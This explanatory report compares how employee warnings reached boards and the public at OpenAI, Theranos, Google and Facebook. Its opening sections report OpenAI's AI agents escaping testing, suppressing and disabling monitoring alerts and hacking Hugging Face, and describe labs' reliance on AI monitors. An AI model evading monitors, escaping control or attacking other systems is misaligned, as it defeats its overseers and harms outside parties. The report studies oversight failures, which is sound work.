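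When the Times story appeared, the public had known for ten weeks that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. The leaked e-mails showed that executives had been warned about monitoring and had continued anyway. Until then, a reader could reasonably have seen the attack as an accident that surprised OpenAI, but the e-mails made it look more like the result of a risk that executives had accepted.

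This reading needs some caution, because complaining about monitoring is very different from predicting that agents will break out and hack another company. Hindsight also favours the employees, since staff at a large company send their managers many warnings and reporters write about the ones that seem to have come true. Still, the employees were right to warn about monitoring. Better monitoring might not have contained the agents, but someone who was watching could have shut them down on the first day, and OpenAI would not have had to learn what was happening from the company that was hacked.

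### California's complaint

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group. He accuses them of unfair and misleading business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which under California law is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. He wants court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit became public.

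The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The employees' e-mails would fit this case well, because written warnings to a company help a great deal in proving that it acted knowingly.

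Yet the state sets out these accusations in the introduction to the complaint without mentioning the two employees' e-mails or any other warning that staff gave executives before the attack. It alleges there that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped, which leaves open whether the company saw the signs and disregarded them or carelessly overlooked them.

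The state relies heavily on OpenAI itself for its facts. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK notes that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is still much larger than the dozen or so incidents the Times described in September, and no leak appears to have included it.

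The state also uses material that OpenAI published. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cited a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The introduction mentions insiders once, where the state attributes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" to "current and former employees". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, used the same words in a public post on X in September, a day after he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano was writing about the whole industry, and he said that joining the board was neither an endorsement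 nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. The quotation is therefore an expert's public opinion and gives the court no evidence of who warned whom before July.

The state probably has so little from inside OpenAI partly because the company handed over so little. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the allegation that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office therefore probably did not get internal e-mails between staff and executives this way. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. This gives current and former employees an official place to report what they know.

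Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models were doing, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from testing environments, which supports his point about other labs. But their disclosures don't resolve the claim that OpenAI withheld information or show what its executives knew beforehand.

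The official inquiries began before the newspaper story. A coalition of 15 states was demanding answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta served his subpoena in September. IBTimes UK dates it to October, probably because he announced it on October 1. The attack was sufficient reason for these actions, and no published source shows that the leaked e-mails led to the lawsuit.

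### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. In the preceding weeks she had objected to the launch of "adult mode", a planned setting in which ChatGPT would produce sexual content for adults, and had raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and gave the reason as "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

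A Wall Street Journal report made the dispute public. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for a stronger federal whistleblower law, treat it as part of a pattern of AI companies silencing their staff. They concede that almost nobody can prove a dismissal like this one was retaliation.

The timing is suspicious, but it would look the same if an unrelated complaint about her had reached the company in those weeks. Readers have only two contradictory statements to go on. To judge between them, an outside investigator would want to know when the male employee complained, what he alleged, and how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar complaints. OpenAI could answer the last question without naming anyone.

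The public also learned very little about the product. It learned that a senior employee thought the launch was dangerous for children, but not what tests she had seen or which safeguards she thought were missing. After the company gave its reason for dismissing her, coverage had to address her conduct as well as her objections. The two employees who e-mailed executives avoided this by staying anonymous.

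### Two public resignations

Jacob Coxon and David Robinson criticized their employers under their own names. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He said the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". His resignation received a great deal of attention, including a TIME story in *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026).

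Coxon's remark contained no new fact about Anthropic, and many of his colleagues in the industry had already said something similar. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by Jasmine Wang and 1,385 others, had warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Signing a statement alongside a thousand colleagues takes little sacrifice, but Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company. That is decent evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

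According to The Indian Express, Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its preparedness framework (its policy for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He resigned around the start of October and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He admitted that resignations like his had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

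Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", because each safeguard comes after the problem, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds much more capable models, to ensure that they make safe choices when nobody is looking.

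The comparison with aviation only partly supports his argument. Airlines became safe in part by investigating crashes and changing the rules afterwards, which is also a kind of trial and error. His argument depends on the failures of advanced AI becoming too large to learn from in this way. That may well be true, but it is a forecast, and OpenAI's managers could look at the same 12 launches and disagree.

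According to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, Robinson wrote in his essay that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running nuclear reactors or protecting the financial system from collapse. OpenAI could rebut this by pointing to such people on its staff, but he would still have a point, because the person in charge of the safety reports ought to have met them.

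Most of the rest is professional judgement. When Robinson wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", he was relying on years of reading test results that outsiders cannot see. That experience gives his opinion weight, but readers must largely take it on trust. The published extracts do not identify any test that OpenAI skipped or any report that it softened.

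By contrast, the two employees who wrote to executives supplied evidence that a court could check against OpenAI's mail server, but they stayed anonymous because they had no permission to talk. Confidentiality agreements probably explain much of this difference. A former employee still bound by one, as Daniel Kokotajlo was, can sign an opinion essay, but anyone revealing an internal e-mail has good reason to stay anonymous.

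OpenAI answered Robinson that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had paused training and withheld a model the month before. This supports its claim that it will slow down, but it did so after agents had got past its safeguards, the sequence Robinson was complaining about. He left the same week the three researchers were dismissed, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the events.

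### What executives and witnesses said afterwards

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for more cautious AI development. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to the news agency ANI. At the end of September, industry leaders met President Trump and signed a non-binding pledge to adopt further safety measures.

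CursDeGuvernare, drawing on Business Insider, describes Amodei's plan and the pledge as part of a debate that Coxon's remarks had stirred up. That reasonably describes the mood, but it does not show that Amodei acted because of Coxon. Four days is a short time to work out a plan for a whole industry. The plan's title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also echoes the employees' July statement, and by September every AI company had the Hugging Face attack to consider. Coxon may have influenced the timing of Amodei's plan more than its content.

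Testimony to Congress has revealed more about monitoring than either resignation did. METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack, and other organisations told Congress how developers monitor models during testing. According to Johnson, they testified that many companies rely primarily on other AI systems for this, or try to restrain the models with written instructions. The testimony was about the industry in general, but if OpenAI worked this way in the spring of 2026, the two employees' concern was reasonable.

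By October, OpenAI was promising better real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It included the promise in its reply to Robinson, but the July attack had already given it enough reason to make the change.

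## Theranos: warnings passed through family, a blogger and a reporter

Two junior laboratory workers at Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, took their concerns to its managers, a state regulator and a director who was the grandfather of one of the workers. Government inspectors later examined the company. No government inspector has published findings on the warnings that OpenAI's staff gave their managers.

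### What the company claimed and what its laboratory saw

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. The Wall Street Journal story that exposed the company, *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015), reported that by 2015 it offered more than 240 blood tests and claimed that its technology needed only a finger prick. Investors valued it at $9 billion. In *USA v. Holmes*, Judge Nguyen (2025) wrote that the company's own machine, the Edison, only ever ran 12 kinds of test. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines and hid this from investors.

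Laboratory workers check a machine by running samples that contain a known amount of a substance. Hasnain's *At Theranos, Many Strategies and Snags* quotes a Journal report of one employee's complaint that these readings were off by more than two standard deviations. A sound machine with ordinary random error is off by that much about one time in 20, so one such reading is little evidence of a fault. But Erika Cheung, who tested patients' samples on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014, testified that the checks failed at alarming rates. She was also told to delete certain data points, according to The Tech Worker Handbook's *What was the whistleblower's path to coming forward?*. If a machine reads 19, 20, 21 and 31 on a sample whose true value is 20, deleting the 31 makes an unreliable machine look accurate.

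Laboratories must also take proficiency tests, in which an accredited organisation sends them samples several times a year. A laboratory passes if its results are close to the average for similar laboratories. Federal rules require it to handle these samples "in the same manner as it tests patient specimens". In early 2014 Theranos ran some of them on both the Edison and ordinary machines, and the results differed on tests for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Former employees told Carreyrou that Sunny Balwani, the company's president, then ordered staff to keep proficiency samples off the Edison and report only the other machines' results. Yet Theranos was routinely using the Edison for those four tests on patients.

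The company's general counsel replied that the Edison had no peer group to compare it with and that preservatives in the samples could skew its results. That may be true, but Theranos still lacked this outside check on the machine it was using on patients.

### Tyler Shultz's complaints

Tyler Shultz joined Theranos as a recent graduate and worked on the team that verified the Edison's tests, according to a case study by Skeet, Lee and Cabral. In March 2014, an employee using the name Colin Ramirez wrote to New York State's public-health laboratory about the company's proficiency tests. The Journal's 2015 story did not identify the employee, but NPR (2022) reported that Tyler had contacted New York's regulators under an alias.

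Stephanie Shulman, who directed the state's programme for evaluating laboratories, replied that the practice he described would violate state and federal requirements. She called it "a form of PT [proficiency testing] cheating" and referred him to the state's investigators. She had never seen the Theranos laboratory, but she could answer clearly because she could compare his description with a written rule.

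On 11 April Tyler e-mailed Holmes under his own name, complaining that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Holmes forwarded the e-mail to Balwani, who replied by belittling Tyler's grasp of basic mathematics and laboratory science. He wrote that he had taken the time to reply only "because you are Mr. Shultz's grandson", as quoted in Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower*. Tyler resigned the same day.

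Techdirt reports that he contacted New York State after he resigned, while the Journal dates the query he sent under an alias to the month before his resignation. Both may be partly right, because the state's health department confirmed that it also received a formal complaint in April.

Cheung also raised her concerns with Balwani, who asked what made her think she was qualified to judge and said she must process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to stay, according to MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*.

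### Dinner with a director

Tyler's grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state in his nineties, sat on the Theranos board and had recruited many of its other members. Tyler and Cheung told him over dinner at his home about problems with the company's hardware, software and quality control. Cheung testified at trial that she told him, "What they're telling you is not actually what's going on internally" (BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

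George Shultz, a Theranos director, received an unusually strong informal warning. Two people who had worked with the machine told him in person what they had seen, and one was his grandson, who had no obvious reason to lie. But Shultz sided with Holmes and believed that his grandson's evidence was false, according to Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*.

Shultz's mistake is easier to understand given what Theranos could show a doubtful director. Holmes had herself added the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies to favourable reports that Theranos had written about itself. At demonstrations, staff let important visitors think that the Theranos machine in front of them was testing their blood. The machine was actually running a "null protocol", while some of the samples went to other companies' machines. It is unclear how much of this Shultz saw, but a director without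 laboratory training who asked Holmes for proof could easily have been reassured.

George Shultz could have checked Theranos's results without the company's help, for example by asking 20 volunteers to give blood at a Theranos centre and at a hospital on the same day. Results vary between laboratories, as Theranos said when patients complained, so one mismatch would have proved little, but a consistent gap across 20 people would have been much harder to explain away. Shultz would still have needed Tyler or Cheung to tell him which tests to order, because Theranos ran some tests on ordinary machines with blood from a vein, and those results would not have shown whether the Edison was accurate. No published account describes him arranging such a comparison or asking an independent expert to do so.

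George Shultz's closeness to both his grandson Tyler and Theranos probably made things worse. He was an investor in the company, and to believe Tyler he would have had to accept that he had brought distinguished colleagues onto the board of a company that was misleading them. Talking to him was also risky. By Tyler's later account, he went to his grandfather's house in 2015 for a private conversation and found two of the company's lawyers waiting upstairs.

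The board had limited power over Holmes, who owned more than half of the company. George Shultz could have demanded an outside test or resigned publicly if Tyler had persuaded him, but he could not have outvoted Holmes as a shareholder.

The other directors were slow to doubt her too. They included Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry and former banker Richard Kovacevich, according to Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial*. On 1 November 2015, two weeks after the Journal's story, Holmes e-mailed directors a message for shareholders. A reply signed "Jim", apparently from the retired general James Mattis, praised "good work by you and your team" and asked whether directors could share her material to calm people down. The exchange is in an exhibit from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2015). Her recipients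 included two physicians, Bill Frist and Bill Foege, so the board had medical knowledge by then. Mattis later testified that at some point he "didn't know what to believe" about Theranos, but he could not say when.

### From a blog post to the Wall Street Journal

The successful route began with Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri who blogged about his profession and had never worked at Theranos. In December 2014 he read a magazine profile of Holmes, found her explanation of the technology far too vague, and posted his doubts. People who already distrusted the company noticed the post, including Richard Fuisz, an inventor whom Theranos had sued over a patent. Fuisz had recently been in touch with the company's former laboratory director. Early in 2015 Clapper called John Carreyrou, a Journal reporter who had consulted him for an earlier story.

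By then the information had passed from the laboratory director to Fuisz, then to Clapper and then to Carreyrou, and Fuisz had a grudge. A newspaper could not responsibly have printed any of it, but Carreyrou could use it to find the laboratory director, who had seen the problems himself.

Adam Rosendorff ran Theranos's clinical laboratory from April 2013 until November 2014. He resigned because he felt pressure to vouch for results he did not trust. The prosecutors Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar (2023) write in *Brief for the United States as Appellee* that he took steps to preserve evidence and considered how best to reveal what was happening.

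Carreyrou also approached Cheung and Tyler, who was unwilling at first. He told NPR that they "were corroborating sources, and that was absolutely critical". They had done different jobs at the company, so they could confirm parts of Rosendorff's account from their own work. Carreyrou also reviewed written evidence that did not depend on anyone's memory. It included internal e-mails, such as Balwani's angry reply to staff who asked which proficiency results to report, and a copy of Shulman's answer to "Colin Ramirez". He also found doctors and patients in Arizona. One doctor described a patient whose potassium tested near a critical level at Theranos and normal at another laboratory three days later.

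Theranos confirmed part of the story before publication. Its outside lawyer, David Boies, acknowledged that the company was not yet using its device for every test it offered. During the reporting, Theranos also deleted a sentence from its website saying that many of its tests needed only a few drops of blood. The general counsel said the deletion was for "marketing accuracy".

The Journal published the story on 15 October 2015. One former senior employee had told Carreyrou that the Edison handled 15 tests at the end of 2014, slightly more than the 12 that later came out in court. The error made no difference to the story, because either number was a small fraction of the tests Theranos sold.

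### Cheung's letter and the federal inspection

In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, about the failed quality checks and what managers had done about them. Inspectors arrived unannounced that month, before the Journal's story came out, so publication cannot have prompted the visit. In a later letter, CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", meaning that it combined a periodic review with an inquiry into complaints. Cheung's letter may therefore have affected what the inspectors looked for more than whether they came.

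Regulators had missed earlier chances. New York had forwarded the April 2014 complaint to CMS, but no published account shows any result from it for well over a year. Prosecutors say that Holmes deceived regulators who visited in 2013 by leading them along a route that passed only other companies' machines. Someone who has worked in a laboratory can tell inspectors which records to ask for and where to find an important room they might otherwise miss.

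The inspectors worked on site until 20 November 2015, and CMS sent Theranos a 121-page report on 25 January 2016. CMS had found that the company kept reporting patients' results after quality checks had failed, and that the laboratory's deficiencies put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos had stopped using the Edison by July 2015, before the inspectors arrived, so their findings about it must have come largely from the laboratory's records. The director who heard his grandson's warnings at dinner did not have those records, though he could have asked for them.

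In its response, Theranos pointed out that CMS had issued no findings on the alleged proficiency-test cheating or on a complaint that an employee had deleted quality-control data. This does not prove the allegations false, but it means the inspection did not confirm the accusation Tyler had first taken to New York. The inspection did confirm the wider problem with quality control, and Holmes conceded at her trial that the CMS report had vindicated the concerns Tyler and Cheung raised about it in early 2014.

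### What it cost the sources

Theranos soon worked out who Carreyrou's sources were. By May 2015 Balwani had texted Holmes the names Tyler, Erika and Adam, and she replied, "I know." Few people had seen the relevant problems and left, so the sources were easy to identify.

Theranos threatened all three with lawsuits. According to Dark Daily, Holmes testified that the company had hired a law firm and threatened Cheung with litigation only to protect trade secrets, though she admitted that she had "mishandled" the response to the Journal's reporting. Theranos designed its own equipment and had real trade secrets. But when Carreyrou asked how it prepared blood samples, the company called that a trade secret too, even though those methods affected the accuracy of patients' results. A company lawyer also threatened to sue the widow of Ian Gibbons, Theranos's former chief scientist, after she spoke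 to Carreyrou.

Tyler said in 2016 that he and his parents had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Uproxx's *$400k And Years Of Harassment* later put the parents' spending at $400,000 to $500,000. He believes that private investigators followed him for more than a year. Someone broke into the car of one of his lawyers and stole notes of their meetings, but nothing published proves who did it. For well over a year, Tyler and his grandfather, George Shultz, communicated mainly through lawyers, and Tyler missed his grandfather's 95th birthday party.

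Tyler Shultz's parents had advised him to leave Theranos quietly, and his family later pressed him to compromise with the company. He refused, but a laboratory worker whose parents could not afford $400,000 in legal fees might have had to compromise.

### Sanctions and convictions

CMS proposed sanctions in a letter dated 18 March 2016, Dark Daily (2016) reported. The proposed sanctions included revoking the laboratory's licence, excluding it from Medicare and banning Holmes from owning or operating a laboratory for two years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS releases Theranos letter, inspection report with more information*. The agency imposed sanctions that July. By late 2016 government penalties had forced Theranos out of consumer blood testing, KQED reported. The company closed in 2018, the year prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani.

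A jury convicted Holmes on 3 January 2022 of one count of conspiracy and three of wire fraud, and the judge sentenced her to 135 months in prison on 18 November (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). All four counts concerned investors. The jury acquitted her on the counts concerning patients, whom Cheung and Tyler had been worried about. A separate jury convicted Balwani in July 2022 on both the investor and the patient counts, and he received nearly 13 years.

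An appeals court upheld the convictions of Holmes and Balwani on 24 February 2025, along with an order to pay victims $452 million, and Holmes has since asked President Trump for early release (Duffy and Gold, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison*). She is reportedly due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*). In 2026, Balwani asked the Supreme Court to review his case (Law360, *USA v. Holmes et al*).

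The query from "Colin Ramirez" reached New York 22 months before CMS sent its report. Theranos tested patients throughout that time and gave some of them false results, for example telling one woman that she had HIV and another that she was miscarrying.

### The comparison with OpenAI's board

At both Theranos and OpenAI, information reached directors through people they knew. OpenAI's directors followed up on some of it by asking for records and explanations. At Theranos, George Shultz had first-hand evidence from two witnesses, which was better than much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, but he apparently did not investigate.

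The other difference was that Tyler and Cheung could turn to regulators. CMS could enter the laboratory, read its records and compare them with existing rules. When McCauley heard about the GPT-4 test in India, no American agency had comparable powers over an AI developer. OpenAI and Microsoft had themselves set the requirement to get approval from the joint safety board. An employee who wrote to a regulator under an alias could not have received an answer like Shulman's, because there was no public rule for an official to quote.

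Writing such rules for AI is harder than it was for blood tests. A laboratory can measure the same sample on two machines, and if the results differ, at least one is wrong. No equivalent check exists for whether a model is safe to release. Still, to enforce the rule that Tyler accused Theranos of breaking, an inspector had to establish only whether the laboratory had treated test samples like patients' samples, and could do so without knowing a patient's true vitamin D level. A government could similarly require developers to run their safety tests on the version of a model that customers will use, and to report all the results. An inspector could check that against the company's logs, even if experts disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

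## Google and Facebook: concerns that left internal message boards

For years, Google and Facebook let staff read and comment on work far outside their own teams, through mailing lists, message boards and shared documents. Thousands of people might know about a controversial project, and any of them might tell a reporter. Theranos, by contrast, had only a few people to suspect when it looked for Carreyrou's sources.

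Facebook's internal network, Workplace, was almost identical to the public Facebook, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*. Employees commented on confidential documents there as casually as other people comment on baby pictures, so concerns could spread well beyond the team that first had them. On 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, one employee complained on Workplace that staff had been reading farewell posts from "trusted, experienced and loved colleagues" who could not in good conscience stay. The complaint leaked, and Nieman Lab reproduced it.

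A wide readership makes leaks likely. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one employee in a thousand would pass a troubling document to a reporter. If 50 people can open the document, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them would leak it. If 5,000 people can open it, the chance is over 99%, and the company has 100 times as many suspects if it leaks.

A complaint on an internal board stays inside the company until someone takes it out, and that person is often not the author.

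### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI to interpret video, which could help the military aim drone strikes. Information about Google's role circulated on an internal mailing list in early 2018. According to VentureBeat, Gizmodo reported the work in March, citing anonymous sources. Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to withdraw from the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". The New York Times obtained the letter in April, when it had more than 3,100 signatures.

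The number of signatories later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Google had about 88,000 workers that summer, so between 3.5% and 5% of the workforce had signed. That is a small share, but Google needed engineers to do the work, and a public dispute could make it harder to hire them.

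Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war': Google employees protest work for the Pentagon*, a spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain itself. That may have been true of the first 3,100, but several hundred more signed after he said this, so the explanation evidently didn't satisfy everyone.

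By mid-April Google was reportedly writing a set of ethical principles (Meyer, 2018, *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*). In May about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, some because of the work itself and others because they thought the company had not been open about it. Fortune (2018) quoted one who had become "less and less impressed" with how managers treated people's concerns.

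On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google let the contract run to its end, though some later accounts describe this as a cancellation. A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms, but left Google free to do other military work.

Employees got much of what they had asked for within three months of the first press report. Press coverage was not the only cause, since the internal argument began before any reporter wrote about it, but publication forced Google to defend the contract to customers and recruits as well as its own staff. Google's promise was less durable than the one in the letter, and the company removed the commitment on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

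### Dragonfly

Google was developing a second controversial project at the same time, and hardly anyone on the message boards knew about it. Dragonfly was a search engine for China that would block results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. It would also link people's searches to their phone numbers. The Intercept (2019) later reported that only about 0.35% of the workforce knew about the project. That is roughly 300 people.

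The fullest account of this secrecy is The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), which cites four people who worked on Dragonfly. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had spent 14 years at Google, spoke under his own name after leaving. The other three still worked there and stayed anonymous. Executives often discussed the project only verbally and took no notes at high-level meetings. They told some staff that they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with colleagues outside the project. One employee said of the leadership, "Their biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations."

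Google requires its legal, privacy and security teams to review each new product, and Zunger had the job of writing Dragonfly's privacy review. He said Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. According to Zunger, when Beaumont heard that reviewers planned to ask whether the system would be safe from hackers and whether users would control their data, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Three sources supported Zunger's general account of Beaumont's attitude. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept, and Google declined to answer its questions.

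Zunger's team nevertheless wrote a report of more than a dozen pages, warning that China would expect Google to serve its system of policing and surveillance and that Google would find it difficult or impossible to refuse. Zunger wanted to present the report to Pichai and other leaders, but he and the security team missed the meeting when it finally took place in June 2017 because nobody had told them about it. He believed they had been left out deliberately. It could have been a scheduling mistake, though an odd one, since their report was on the agenda.

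The Intercept revealed Dragonfly on 1 August 2018 (Reisinger, *Is Google Planning a Censored Search Engine for China?*, 2018). Managers quickly shut off access to documents about the project and restored it one document at a time, according to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018). By then the subject had reached the internal boards, where one employee posted a link to the story and wrote that the project was "just as bad as the leak mentions". The employee had asked to leave the project, and a vice president would explain the work only to someone who agreed verbally to keep it secret. New sources inside Google also confirmed the plans to Reuters, Bloomberg and several other news organisations.

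Some staff supported the project, arguing that boycotting China would not improve anything there. That is a reasonable view, and Google might have persuaded more people of it by making the case before the leak.

The leak also informed people whose job was to check the project. In mid-August The Intercept reported that the Dragonfly team had been using a Beijing-based website to help build the search engine. Members of Google's privacy team complained that the resulting data system had been kept from them, and Google shut the system down. Two sources told The Intercept (2018) that this effectively ended work on Dragonfly. If they are right, Google's own reviewers stopped the project after being alerted by the reporting, and outside protest played at most an indirect part.

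Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder and a board member of its parent company, told staff that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until The Intercept exposed it. He had reason to say this even if it was false, but some evidence supports him. Managers had forbidden the Dragonfly teams to discuss the project with Brin or other top leaders, and one source guessed that he had known very little.

In December 2018 an executive told Dragonfly's staff that Google had no plans to launch the project and would move them to other projects. The Intercept (2019) obtained his message too, although he had marked it "confidential – do not forward". A Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

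### Timnit Gebru's e-mail

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT now use. In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Gebru's manager could read her a list of objections but was not allowed to send it to her.

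On 1 December Gebru sent two e-mails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after giving her team time to prepare. She sent the second to an internal list called Brain Women and Allies. She told its members to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them, described how the company had treated her paper, and suggested considering "what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside".

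Kacholia rejected the offer the next day. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote. She added that parts of the message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru posted on Twitter that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had fired her for that message, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Dean told staff that she had set conditions for staying and that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Google has kept to that account. Gebru had offered to resign, but on a later date that she would choose. Google brought the date forward and cited a different e-mail as a reason, which it would not have needed to do if it were only accepting her offer. "Fired" is probably the better word, though her offer made it easy for Google to call her departure a resignation.

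Within days of Gebru's complaint to colleagues on the list, Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published both her message and Dean's message to staff. Gebru no longer had access to her account, so someone else must have supplied her message, most likely one of the hundreds of people who had received it.

Once the two accounts of the paper were published, readers could compare them. Dean wrote that Gebru's team had shared the paper a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Dean's message also acknowledged that someone had approved the paper for submission. Leaving out some research does not necessarily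 make a paper unfit for publication, and Simonite reports that many of the AI researchers who passed copies around found this one unremarkable.

*Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* (Kahn, 2020) appeared the day after the researcher left. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

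Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, believed sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru's departure. She ran a program to search her work e-mail for notes she had kept on incidents of discrimination, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. This set off an automatic security alarm. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, alleging that she had taken confidential documents out of the company.

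### Sophie Zhang's farewell memo

Sophie Zhang was a junior data scientist at Facebook. In her spare time, and with her managers' knowledge, she looked for fake accounts that politicians were using to mislead their own citizens. In Honduras, she traced a crude network of fake accounts to an employee of the president. She told her manager, her manager's manager, the threat intelligence team and several others. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) quotes her as saying that everyone agreed it was bad, but "people couldn't agree on whose job it was to deal with it". Facebook took almost a year to act.

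Facebook dismissed her in 2020. She has said she was neglecting her official duties, so the company had an ordinary reason to dismiss her. She turned down a $64,000 severance package that would have required her silence, according to Fox Business' *Facebook whistleblower turned down $64G severance package*.

On her last day, Zhang posted a memo of about 7,800 words on Facebook's internal forum. Departing employees often leave a note there, though rarely one that long. She asked for it to stay private because she feared for her safety and did not want to disrupt the company's work on the coming American election. BuzzFeed News obtained the memo and published parts of it on 14 September 2020, arguing that they were clearly in the public interest, as Fox News reported.

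Accounts differ on the memo's length. Popovich (2020) gives 6,600 words in *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Failed to Act on Worldwide Political Manipulation*. MIT Technology Review's *She risked everything to expose Facebook. Now she’s telling her story* reports that BuzzFeed had an abridged version, which probably explains the difference.

Whoever leaked the memo did so against the wishes of Zhang, the person it most exposed. She had written about governments that had reason to resent her, and because she had worked alone, Facebook could not have hidden her identity from them. In favor of the leak, she had already spent years raising her concerns with her managers and several teams, and the memo concerned the elections of people who had no other way to learn what she had found.

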